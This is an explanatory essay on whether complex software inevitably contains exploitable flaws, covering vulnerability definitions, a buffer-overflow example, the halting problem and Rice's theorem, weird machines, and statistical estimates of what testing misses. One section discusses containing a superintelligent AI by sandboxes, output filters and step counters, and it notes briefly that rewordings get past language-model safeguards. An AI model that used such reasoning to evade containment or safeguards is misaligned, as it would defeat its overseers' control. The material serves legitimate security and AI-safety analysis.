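# Whether attackers will inevitably find flaws in complex systems after release

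## What the claim says and how to test it

A familiar claim in computer security is that someone will break any complex system after its release, however carefully its makers worked. Teachers usually explain this by an imbalance between defending and attacking. *Why Security is Hard*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides, says the defender must find and remove every exploitable flaw, while the attacker needs only one. People often add that no single procedure can check all programs, and that no amount of testing covers every input a program might receive.

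Experts disagree about how far the claim goes. In *A Plea for Simplicity*, Schneier (1999) called complexity the worst enemy of security and predicted that security would get worse as systems grew more complex. In *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*, Böhme (2025) compares security tools to fishing nets and argues that some fish will slip through every net. Firefox's developers take the opposite view in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (a zero-day is a vulnerability for which the maker has not yet released a fix). After an AI model helped them fix 271 vulnerabilities in one release in 2026, they wrote that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. The main evidence against the claim predates these AI models and consists of a few programs, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler, whose developers proved mathematically that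 the code does what they specified.

### A flaw, a specification, a test and a proof

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner meant to forbid. The definition in *Vulnerability*, from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, is based on a security policy, a set of rules about who may do what, including unwritten rules. NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the American standards institute, collects more than a dozen definitions, one of which is just "the inability to withstand adversity". Everything is vulnerable in that sense, which makes the claim true by definition, so testing it requires the narrower definition based on security policy. Deciding which flaws meet even that definition takes judgement. When an AI scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, the maintainers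 accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, as curl's lead developer recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

A small function shows how the other terms work. Suppose a file format stores a person's name and puts in front of it a two-byte number, n, giving the name's length. A program loads the file into memory and calls this function:

```
read_name(file):
    n = the first two bytes of file, as a number
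    name = a space of 64 bytes
    copy the next n bytes of file into name
    return the n bytes in name
```

The code never checks n. If n is 200, the function writes 136 bytes past the end of its space, overwriting whatever the program keeps there, and an attacker who chose those bytes may be able to take control. If n is 60 but the file ends after five bytes of name, the function reads on and returns 55 bytes of unrelated memory. MITRE's *CWE-130*, an entry in a public catalogue of programming weaknesses, describes the same mistake in a program that reads messages from a network. The best-known case is Heartbleed, in which a false length made the software return memory that could include private cryptographic keys.

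A specification states precisely what a system must and must not do. A specification for this function might require that, for every file, the function read only bytes that belong to the file and write only inside the 64-byte space. The function would have to return the n bytes after the length field if n is at most 64 and the file contains that many, and otherwise report an error.

Each test runs the program on one input. A developer who tries the function on a hundred real files, all with names shorter than 64 bytes, sees a hundred correct results. A fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program many generated inputs, would do better. Of the 65,536 values that two bytes can hold, 65,471 are larger than 64, so a random length almost always triggers the fault. Schneier therefore went too far in writing that "no amount of beta testing can uncover a security flaw", though he was right that ordinary use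 seldom supplies the inputs an attacker would choose. No tester can try every input, since there are 2^512 possible names of exactly 64 bytes alone, or roughly 10^154.

A proof covers every possible file at once. If the programmer adds a line before the copy that reports an error when n is greater than 64 or greater than the number of bytes left in the file, the copy runs only when n ≤ 64. It writes to positions 0 to n − 1, and n − 1 is at most 63, so every write stays inside the space. The same reasoning works for the reads, except that the function reads two bytes before it checks anything, and a file might be only one byte long. This problem comes to light only when someone attempts the proof, which fails at that line until the programmer adds a second check.

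Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, under stated assumptions. The argument above assumes that the compiler translates the code faithfully and that the processor executes it correctly. Engineers call everything that a proof or security guarantee assumes to work the trusted computing base. A proof also covers only the properties in its specification. For example, read_name can meet its specification and still let in a "name" that is really the path to a password file, which can do damage if another part of the program uses the name to decide where to save a file.

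### Four events between a flaw and harm

People who say that attackers will find a flaw usually run together four events, and the earlier ones can happen without the later ones:

1. The system contains a flaw at release.
2. Someone could find the flaw with realistic skill, tools and money.
3. An attacker finds it before the defender has fixed it for users.
4. The attack causes harm.

Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox, so the flaws existed and could be found. The chain from flaw to attack stopped there, although it is hard to rule out that an attacker had quietly found a few of them first. Adversarial discovery means finding a vulnerability by deliberately searching for it, whether the aim is to repair it, as with Mozilla, or to attack.

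The number of flaws a search finds depends heavily on the method. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), a team at Arizona State University found about 300 flaws in the Linux kernel with older GPT models. Improved workflows raised the count to about 600, and training on the properties of known flaws raised it to about 1,000. The count from one search is therefore a poor guide to how many flaws the next could find.

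Whether attackers act on a flaw before defenders do depends on the order of several events. CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* lists six: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users have the fix, the public learns of the flaw, code to exploit it becomes public, and attacks begin. Only 70 orders are possible because of a few constraints, such as that a vendor must know about a flaw before fixing it. In the best orders, users have the fix before the public learns of the flaw, and in the worst, attacks begin before any of the other events.

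The list rightly separates a fix that is ready from a fix that users have. The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published in source code and when it reaches users' machines. This gap is dangerous because a published fix points to the flaw it repairs. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites earlier research finding that both disclosures and patches made attacks more frequent in the short run. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the new tools favour defenders, if defenders can patch and get the patches to users quickly.

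Public records show only roughly whether flaws are fixed before they are exploited. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, gathered 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found a dated fix for only 590. After they excluded bulk catalogue entries and same-day pairs, the recorded fix came before the recorded exploitation for 307 flaws and after it for 59, by a median of 7.6 days. Most of the exploitation dates are the day a catalogue listed the flaw, so the attacks may have begun earlier and the true order may differ.

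Harm requires more than a successful exploit. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor argues that defenders are winning as long as finding and exploiting a flaw undetected costs more than the assets are worth. A sandbox, which confines a program to a small part of the machine, forces the attacker to find a second flaw. Scrambling stored passwords makes them less useful to a thief. Monitoring reverses the usual imbalance between attacker and defender, because an intruder must then avoid every mistake that could raise an alarm.

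Attackers exploit a small share of flaws. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in those months. For 23.43% of the 495, evidence of exploitation dated from the day of publication or earlier. Because an attacker needs only one flaw, a low rate per flaw can still mean a high rate per system. If each published flaw had an independent 1.4% chance of exploitation, a program with 100 flaws would have a 76% chance that at least one would be exploited (1 − 0.986^100), and a program with 300 would have a chance above 98%. Real flaws are not independent or equally attractive to attackers. A third of Garrity's exploited flaws were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, so the average rate may be far too low for one product and far too high for another.

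### Three meanings of "inevitable"

In its strictest sense, the claim is that every complex system must, as a matter of logic, contain a vulnerability that someone could find. One counterexample refutes a universal claim, and seL4 provides one. Its developers proved that the kernel behaves as they specified, and seL4's *Verification* points out that this excludes whole classes of common error, including buffer overflows like the one in the name reader. But seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* describes the assumptions as the place "where fault can still occur", and seL4's developers concede that users may expect things of the kernel that the proofs do not yet cover. The proof does show that complexity doesn't force code to depart from its specification.

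Böhme gives two reasons why nobody can guarantee that a system has no remaining flaws. People discover some of the necessary security properties only after an attack has violated them, and every proof concerns a model of the system, which may differ from the machine in use. Both are good reasons to distrust a guarantee, but they don't show that a flaw exists, as Böhme's image of a fish that always slips through the net implies.

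"Inevitable" can also mean nearly certain for systems built in the usual way, by writing code, testing it and fixing the flaws found. In this sense the claim is a forecast, and the record supports it well. Böhme notes that one person at the 2024 Pwn2Own hacking contest exploited Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. Mozilla admits that the industry had long considered zero exploits an unrealistic goal and tried instead to make exploits very expensive. One verified kernel has no bearing on this forecast, because its developers did not build it in the usual way. A large, ordinary, heavily attacked program in which capable searchers stopped finding flaws would count against it. Mozilla predicts that Firefox will become such a program.

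Alternatively, flaws may be certain only because nobody will pay to prevent them. Schneier leaned towards this reading in a 1999 essay, arguing that with no security standards and no liability for insecure software, makers had an economic incentive to sell the lowest quality the market would bear. seL4 doesn't rule this out either. It is evidence of what a determined group can achieve, but the makers of other software may still decide that the price is too high.

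Researchers on industrial accidents debated a similar claim. Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, argued that complexity makes failures inevitable and that added safeguards can create new kinds of accident. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, replied that he had considered only one remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. Designers can also remove hazards, simplify, and cut the links between parts. They attribute the safety of air traffic control to designers who divided the airspace into sectors that hardly interact. Simpler designs usually achieve the same basic goals with some loss of function or efficiency, so many "inevitable" accidents result from a trade-off. The comparison with security is imperfect because an accident needs an unlucky combination of events, while an attacker looks for that combination on purpose.

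### What "complex" could mean

The simplest measure of complexity is size. Curl has about 185,000 lines of C, far more than one reader can hold in mind. But a short program can also be hard to analyse if its parts interact. When curl first appeared under that name in 1998, it had 3,300 lines and 24 command-line options. If each option were an on-off switch, users could have run it in 2^24 ways, or nearly 17 million. Schneier meant this sort of complexity when he listed options, functions, interfaces and interactions. Perrow added tight coupling, in which a change in one part quickly affects many others.

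A changing environment poses a different difficulty. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) summarises a 1980 scheme by the software researcher Meir Lehman, which divides programs into three kinds. Some follow entirely from a formal specification, some solve a precisely stated problem by approximating the real world, and others mechanise a human activity and become part of the world they serve. Programs of the third kind can become vulnerable without any change to their code. In Schneier's example, Word and Excel became a security problem once people began to spread viruses through document macros. There are also systems for which nobody can write a specification, because nobody can say precisely what behaviour is acceptable.

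These meanings call for different remedies. Size makes a proof harder to complete, interaction is a reason to separate the parts, and a changing environment means repeating the work. Without a specification, there is nothing to prove. The choice of meaning can also decide the question in advance. If a system is complex only when nobody can verify it, then no verified system is complex, and seL4 stopped being complex when its developers finished the proof. A fair test therefore requires fixing the meaning beforehand. Mozilla describes Firefox as "complex, but not arbitrarily complex", because people designed it in modules that they could reason about. Its developers add that AI-written code could outgrow human understanding and again make flaws harder to find.

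### Three cases and an order of checks

Three kinds of system are different enough to test the claim. The first is heavily tested software such as curl, whose maintainers had still confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. The second is formally verified software, such as seL4, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart, and CompCert, which translates C code into machine code with a proof that the translation preserves its meaning. The third is a language model with safeguards, which are training, filters or monitors meant to stop it from giving harmful help. Its vulnerabilities are often wordings of a request that get the help anyway, and it has no complete specification of what "harmful" covers.

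Anyone judging a particular system can first ask whether the theorem that no procedure can check all programs has any bearing on it. They can then estimate what testing has missed, compare how fast attackers and defenders find flaws, and ask who pays for the search and the repairs. If these steps leave too much doubt, the judgment depends on whether someone has proved the system correct, or could, and on what such a proof would leave out. For a trained neural network, they also need to check which of its properties anyone can prove and how well its safeguards hold up against attackers who know how they work. If the answers are poor, the remaining option is to put verified software around the network and limit what a bad output can do.

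## Check what undecidability rules out

The argument that no single procedure can check all programs goes back to Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). The paper described an abstract computer, now called a Turing machine, with a fixed set of rules and an unlimited tape for memory. Some precisely stated questions about such machines have no general method of solution. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can do this correctly in every case, so computer scientists call the problem undecidable.

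The proof is short. Suppose someone had written a program, halts(p, i), that always finishes and always answers correctly. A second program could then use it:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) answers "stops", loop forever
    otherwise, stop
```

When contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if halts returns "stops", and it stops if halts returns "runs forever". Either answer is wrong, so nobody can write halts.

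Anyone who runs a program that halts will eventually see it halt, but the halting problem is undecidable because no general method can confirm that a program will run forever. The same limit applies to finding flaws. A searcher with unlimited time who tries every input for longer and longer will eventually trigger any out-of-bounds write that exists, but no general method can confirm that a program has none.

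### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. In modern terms, if a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. Behaviour here means the output a program gives for each input, or its failure to give one. Rice wrote that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive", where "completely recursive" means roughly "decidable".

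Rice's theorem doesn't cover the property "never writes outside its buffer" as stated, because the property depends on how a program runs. A buffer is a reserved stretch of memory, like the 64 bytes in read_name. Two programs can give the same output for every input even though one of them writes a byte past the end of its buffer and then restores the old value. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College call questions about how a program runs structural, and some of these are decidable. One example from the slides is whether a machine ever uses more than 500 cells of tape on a given input. A machine that stays within 500 cells has finitely many configurations, so it must eventually stop or repeat one. The question can therefore be answered by running the machine until it stops, repeats a configuration or uses a 501st cell.

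The theorem applies to the buffer property if we run each program with a monitor that prints ALARM as soon as the program writes outside its buffer, and count that message as part of the output. The property then becomes "never prints ALARM, whatever the input", which depends only on behaviour. A program that does nothing has this property, and one that immediately writes past the end of its buffer lacks it.

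Suppose someone has a checker that decides this property for every program. It would also reveal whether any program A stops on any input i:

1. Write a new program, T, that ignores its own input. T first runs A on i inside an interpreter, a program that carries out another program's instructions one at a time. The interpreter keeps all of A's data in memory that T may use, so nothing A does can raise the alarm.
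2. If A stops, T then writes one byte past the end of its buffer.
3. T therefore raises the alarm if A stops on i, and never raises it if A runs forever.
4. Give the text of T to the checker. Its answer about the alarm is also the answer about A.

Writing T is mechanical, and nobody has to run it. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

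The same construction proves the general theorem. Suppose that a program that runs forever on every input has the property in question, and that some program B lacks it. Let T be a program that runs A on i and then runs B on T's own input. If A never stops on i, T runs forever on every input, so it has the property. If A stops, T behaves like B and lacks the property. If the endless program lacks the property instead, we choose a B that has it, and T then has the property exactly when A stops on i.

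### From every program to one program

None of this implies that any particular program has a flaw. The theorem means that every proposed checker fails on some program, but it does not provide a single program that defeats every checker. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. The corrected read_name is a similar case, since a few lines of reasoning cover every possible file, and seL4 is a much larger one.

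Some individual programs do resist proof, and mathematicians have a fair idea of how small they can be. In the busy beaver game, players choose a number of internal states and look for the Turing machine of that size that runs longest from a blank tape before stopping. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that the record for five states and two symbols is 47,176,870 steps. The researcher Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this value. The proof required determining whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops, and the team checked all of it with Coq, a program that verifies formal proofs. Automated methods settled all but 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have found the pattern by running the machine.

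Blanchard and colleagues believe that, even for some machines with only six states, determining whether they halt is a hard mathematical problem. They also describe a 748-state machine that stops exactly when a standard set of axioms for mathematics contradicts itself. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, those axioms cannot prove that the machine runs forever unless they are contradictory. Much smaller machines can encode famous conjectures. A 25-state machine stops exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. Proving that this machine runs forever would therefore prove the conjecture.

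CSER argues that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. The six-state machines count somewhat against this, because they turned up in a search through all small machines and nobody designed them to be difficult. But a programmer, unlike someone who has to analyse whatever machine comes next on a list, can discard a design that nobody can analyse and write one that is easier to prove.

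### Analysers that may answer "don't know"

An analyser can get around Rice's theorem if it doesn't have to give a definite answer in every case. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that examine a Turing machine and output HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. In security, an analyser is sound if it never declares a flawed program safe, and complete if it recognises every safe program. Under Rice's theorem, no analyser can be sound and complete and always finish, but one can be sound and always finish if it sometimes answers UNKNOWN.

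Many such analysers overestimate which states a program can reach. They compute a simpler, larger set that is sure to contain all the reachable states. If the larger set contains no bad state, the program is safe. Nearly all the automated methods in the five-state proof worked this way.

An analyser for read_name might record only the range of each number. After the check, n is between 0 and 64, so the last write is at position 63 or earlier and the code is safe. Suppose another line sets k to the last bit of n and writes to position 64 × k × (1 − k). Since k is either 0 or 1, the position is always 0. But the analyser has recorded only that k and 1 − k each lie between 0 and 1, so it calculates a range of 0 to 64 and warns of a write just past the end. The programmer can remove this false alarm by writing to position 0 directly.

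If a team accepts only code that its analyser can confirm has a certain property, its software will have that property. Rice's theorem, which is about programs in general, doesn't prevent this. However, programmers must rewrite some correct code because the analyser can't confirm it. Type systems involve the same trade-off when a compiler rejects a program that would have run without error.

### Simpler input formats

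Designers can also make the question easier before anyone writes the program. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) starts from the point that verifying programs is undecidable in general, but checking whether an input is valid need not be. In its approach, language-theoretic security, the designer treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language and works out how powerful a machine must be to recognise them. A finite-state machine, which remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in, is enough for the simplest formats. Nested brackets of unlimited depth also require a stack. The most permissive formats require a full Turing machine, and a malicious input may then keep the parser, the part of a program that reads input, running forever. The paper recommends using a parser strong enough for the format and no stronger.

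Formats with length fields rank above nested brackets in this scheme, because one value determines the structure of what follows. Limiting the length makes them easy to recognise again. If the name format puts the more significant length byte first and allows at most 64 bytes of name, a finite-state machine with 68 states can recognise every valid file. It needs one state to start, one for after a first byte of zero, 65 to count the bytes still to come, and one for rejection.

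Simple formats help when two programs must read a message in the same way. If the programs differ, an attacker may be able to send a message that a security filter reads as harmless and the program behind it reads as a command. A procedure can decide whether two grammars accept the same messages for the simpler classes of format, but no general procedure can do this for ambiguous grammars or more complex classes.

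Sassaman and colleagues go further and attribute the endless run of zero-days in certain protocols to designs that require programmers to solve undecidable problems. That may be right for formats such as PDF, which can contain JavaScript programs, but it can't be the usual explanation. read_name reads a format that is about as simple as a format can be, and its programmer still forgot the check.

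### Finite machines

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m states. If it runs for more than 2^m steps without new input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. Halting and the buffer property are therefore both decidable for real computers.

This doesn't make it practical to check the states one by one. A device with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 of them, or about 10^2466. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) suggests about 2^80 as a tractable scale and points out that checking one finite computer this way requires a much larger one. But listing states is the most computationally demanding method. The proof about read_name covers all 65,536 lengths with one inequality, and its size doesn't depend on the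 number of possible names.

### Weird machines

Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* uses the finite view to explain what an attacker does with a flaw. It describes the software a developer intends to write as a finite-state machine, which the actual program imitates on a general-purpose computer. The computer has many more states than the intended machine. Some of the computer's states correspond to intended states, and some occur briefly on the way between them. Dullien calls the rest weird states.

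A programming mistake or a hardware fault can put a computer into a weird state, in which the program keeps applying its normal steps to data they were not written for. Each input from the attacker then works like an instruction for a second, unintended computer, called the weird machine. An exploit is a program for this machine that violates a security property. To show that a flaw is harmless, a defender has to show that no such program exists, even though nobody has documented the machine's instructions. Experts often get this wrong, and Dullien concludes that unexploitable flaws are the exception if attackers have enough time to prepare.

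Dullien nevertheless proves that one program is unexploitable. The program is a small server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs and returns a secret to anyone who sends the matching password. The attacker may pause the server once and flip any one bit of memory outside the processor's registers.

In one version, each entry contains a pointer to the next. The attacker adds and removes entries to arrange the memory, then flips a bit so that a pointer is off by one cell. The server now treats one of the attacker's stored secrets as a password. When the attacker sends that password, the server deletes the misaligned entry, which overwrites the defender's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker then sends that number and receives the defender's secret.

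The other version keeps the pairs in a plain array without pointers. Dullien proves that anything an attacker can achieve against this version by flipping a bit, the attacker could also achieve without the flip in at most 10,000 extra steps. There are 2^32 possible passwords, so 10,000 more guesses add only about two in a million to the chance of success. The proof assumes that the server is secure when nobody tampers with its memory, and it covers only a single flipped bit in a 45-line program. The array is also slower, because the server may have to search all 5,000 entries. Still, the two servers do the same job and only one gives this attacker an advantage, so a commentary in Communications of the ACM goes too far in calling exploitability "an endemic property of the target" if it means that every target has it.

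### The same dispute about AI

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the halting problem to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. Their proof has the same form as the buffer proof. They imagine a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine and then harms people, so a procedure that could always predict harm would solve the halting problem. To apply this to a superintelligent AI, they assume that the AI can simulate any Turing machine and perform at least one harmful operation. They dismiss formal verification because it works only for restricted programs. The theorem does not support the title of the Max Planck Society's press release about the result, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

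CSER replied that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. This is a demanding condition for AI agents, some of which write and run their own code. The proof of Rice's theorem contains a better reply. The interpreter in step 1 can run any program, but its design ensures that it never writes outside the memory set aside for it. This is true even though whether the program inside will stop is undecidable in general. Likewise, a working sandbox prevents an AI from writing outside it, whatever code the AI runs. Harm done through the AI's answers to people would need a separate check.

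Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment very strictly. The control must stop the AI whenever it would do harm and let it act in all other cases. Their proof doesn't rule out a control that blocks every action it cannot confirm as safe. Such a control might block so much that the AI becomes useless, which is a serious objection, but a practical rather than a logical one.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with about 40 five-state machines that nobody had then proved to run forever. The busy beaver proof has since established whether each five-state machine halts. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) continues the broader argument, using Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. The interpreter is a counterexample to the strongest reading of that claim, because it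 is as expressive as a program can be and its memory use stays within known limits.

Melo and colleagues accept that no procedure can check every possible AI, and propose building AI systems that always halt. Their simplest case is a trained neural network with fixed weights and an input of L bits. It performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, so someone could in principle write it out as a table with one row for each of the 2^L possible inputs. If a program can decide whether an output is acceptable for a given input, checking every row settles whether the network always behaves acceptably. A 20-bit input gives about a million rows. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, at eight bits per pixel, has 6,272 bits and gives about 10^1888 rows. The obstacle is the amount of computation, so it is worth looking for proofs that cover many inputs at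 once.

Melo and colleagues are wrong, however, to suggest that guaranteed halting is enough to make such properties decidable. A program could take a number n, run program A on input i for n steps, and misbehave only if A has stopped by then. It would halt for every n, but deciding whether it ever misbehaves would again solve the halting problem, so guaranteeing decidability also requires a limit on the input n.

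Checking a single output is much easier, since it only requires running the system, waiting for it to halt and applying the judge. Melo and colleagues propose a filter that checks every output this way and replaces any it rejects with an acceptable default. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and a judge for a language model would need the missing specification of "harmful".

The halting problem returns when a language model runs in a loop. A model normally stops after a fixed maximum amount of text, but an agent that keeps calling the model and feeding the results back in may never finish. Melo and colleagues suggest either a counter that ends the run or a penalty that grows with time until the AI has no reason to continue. The counter is safer, because the penalty works only if the AI pursues the goal its designers wrote down. An agent with limits on its steps, its memory and the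 data it reads is again a finite system, but a very large one. If it reads L bits of new input at each of 1,000 steps, there are up to 2^(1000L) different input sequences.

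## Estimate what testing leaves undiscovered

Most software is released after testing but without a proof that it is correct. Passing tests shows that the program handled those inputs, but its makers also want to know how likely it is to fail on the next one. Statistical methods can estimate this if the tests resemble the program's future use, and can also give a rough count of undiscovered flaws. Both estimates become much less reliable when someone chooses inputs to break the program.

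### The rule of three

Suppose that each test fails with the same unknown probability, p, and that no test affects another. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n
```

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. By this result, called the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability after n tests without a failure is about 3/n. If p were higher, fewer than one tester in 20 would see no failures in n tests.

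The developer who tried read_name on a hundred real files can therefore conclude that it fails on at most about 3% of such files. If 3,000 files produced no failures, the limit would be 1 in 1,000. Running the same file 3,000 times would add nothing, because the rule requires files drawn independently from those that users will open.

For a program that runs continuously, hours take the place of tests, and the limit after T hours without a failure is 3/T failures per hour. Civil aviation conventionally requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Supporting that figure would take three billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Fixing the fault changes the program and may introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester restarts the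 count after a fix.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that nobody can establish such low failure rates by testing. They also rejected a shortcut in which separate teams write the same program and the versions run side by side. If the versions failed independently, two that each failed in one hour out of 32,000 would both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. A thousand computers could test each version to the one-in-32,000 level in four days. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson in the 1980s, 27 versions of one program failed together more often than independence would predict. Showing that a particular pair is independent enough would require testing the pair for billions of hours.

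*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar limit on what failure-free testing can show. Suppose an engineer starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After T hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is T/(T + t). A program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 10,000, and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of running for a billion. An engineer who is confident that it will run for a billion hours must have got nearly all of that confidence from something other than the tests, such as a very simple design or a proof.

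Modest targets are a different matter. If one failure in 1,000 hours is acceptable, a hundred computers can support the claim in 30 hours.

### Why the remaining flaws are rare

Testing tends to remove common flaws first, so most of the flaws that survive it are rare. *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (Adams, 1984) used IBM's failure records to estimate how often each flaw in several products would cause trouble on one machine. About a third of the flaws would do so only once in roughly 5,000 years of running, and a few percent caused most of the failures. Adams therefore saw little benefit for most customers in installing fixes for the rare flaws in advance. This advice is sensible only when failures happen by accident, because an attacker can trigger a rare flaw deliberately.

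Rare flaws also matter more in popular software. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimates on his blog, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, that curl's library has thirty billion installations. If every copy ran constantly, a flaw that appeared once every 5,000 years in one copy would appear about six million times a year across all of them.

When some flaws show up far more often than others, each new flaw takes more testing to find than the last. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that each show up about once in a thousand random inputs, another 100 that each show up about once in ten thousand, another 100 about once in a hundred thousand, and so on. Ten thousand inputs would expose nearly all of the first group and about 63% of the second. Exposing nearly all of the second group and about 63% of the third would take a hundred thousand inputs. Each tenfold increase in testing therefore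 finds about 100 more flaws.

*Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) found this pattern in practice by running two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four years of processor time. Twice as many machines could find the same flaws in half the time. But the number of machines needed to find new flaws within a fixed time grew exponentially with the number of flaws. A tester might have to double the number of machines for each additional flaw they wanted to find in 24 hours.

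This applies to attackers as well. If a defender has already done a lot of fuzzing, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need a much larger budget to find something new. An attacker using a different method might find a new flaw without the larger budget, because how rare a flaw is depends on how people search for it, as with the missing length check in read_name.

### Fuzzing as species discovery

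*STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (Böhme, 2018) uses ecology to estimate what a fuzzer has missed. It treats each generated input as an animal that a biologist catches, and each distinct behaviour of the program, such as a path through its code, as a species. A biologist who keeps catching species they haven't caught before has probably not seen them all.

The Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed, estimates the chance that the next input will show a new behaviour. That chance is about f₁/n, where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. The reason is that any input in the sample can be treated as if it came after all the others. Its behaviour would then be new only if no other input had produced it, which is true of f₁ of the n inputs.

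Suppose a fuzzer has run ten million inputs without a crash, and 50 paths have each appeared exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next input has about a 5 in a million chance of taking a new path. If every remaining vulnerability lies on a path the fuzzer has not yet taken, the chance that the next input triggers one is no higher. The rule of three gives a tighter limit here, 3 in ten million, but the Good–Turing estimate also shows whether the fuzzer is still reaching new code and is worth running for longer.

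Neither figure gives the number of flaws, because a chance of one in a million could come from one flaw or from a thousand that are each much less likely to be triggered. Modern fuzzers also complicate the calculation because they concentrate on variations of inputs that recently reached new code, so their inputs are not independent.

### Counting with two searchers

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate the total number of flaws in a program from two searches of it.

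Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and six appear on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 40, or 15%. If the first team's finds are a fair sample of all the flaws, the second team found about 15% of the total as well. Its 30 finds are 15% of 200, so the program has about 200 flaws:

```
total ≈ 40 × 30 / 6 = 200
```

The teams found 64 different flaws (40 + 30 − 6), which leaves about 136 of the estimated 200 that neither team found. The estimate is rough because it depends on the few flaws both teams found. With three shared flaws instead of six, the estimated total would be 400, and with ten it would be 120.

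The more serious problem is that searchers tend to miss the same kinds of flaws. Suppose the program has 500 flaws, of which 300 are of a kind that neither team knows how to recognise. The first team finds 40 of the other 200, and the second finds 30. If the two searches are otherwise independent, about six flaws will appear on both lists, and the formula again gives 200. That estimate covers only the flaws the teams could recognise, and there is no sign in the data of the other 300.

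Partial similarity between the teams also lowers the estimate. If both tend to find the same easy flaws, they might share 15 instead of six, and the estimated total drops to 80. A large overlap between two scanners built in similar ways is therefore weak evidence that few flaws remain. Agreement between a fuzzer, a human reviewer and a language model would be stronger evidence. If the teams divide the program between them, they share few finds even when few flaws remain, so the estimate is too high.

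### When an attacker picks the inputs

A reliability estimate treats future inputs as random draws from ordinary use, but attackers choose their inputs. Suppose a program writes outside its memory only when an eight-byte field in a file holds one particular value. A fuzzer trying a million random values per second would need about 585,000 years to make 2^64 attempts, the number of possible values. Someone who reads the code may see the value in a comparison and simply enter it. The program could therefore meet the aviation target in ordinary use and still fail on an attacker's first attempt.

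Defenders can read the code too, and some fuzzers extract such values automatically, but defenders have to do this for every unusual condition in the program. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that the most important flaws lie behind long chains of unlikely conditions, such as error handling or events that have to coincide. A defender's automated search has a fixed budget and must not damage live systems, whereas an attacker can concentrate on one target for as long as it takes. Livshits writes that when such a search finds nothing, often it just did not reach the conditions where a flaw could appear.

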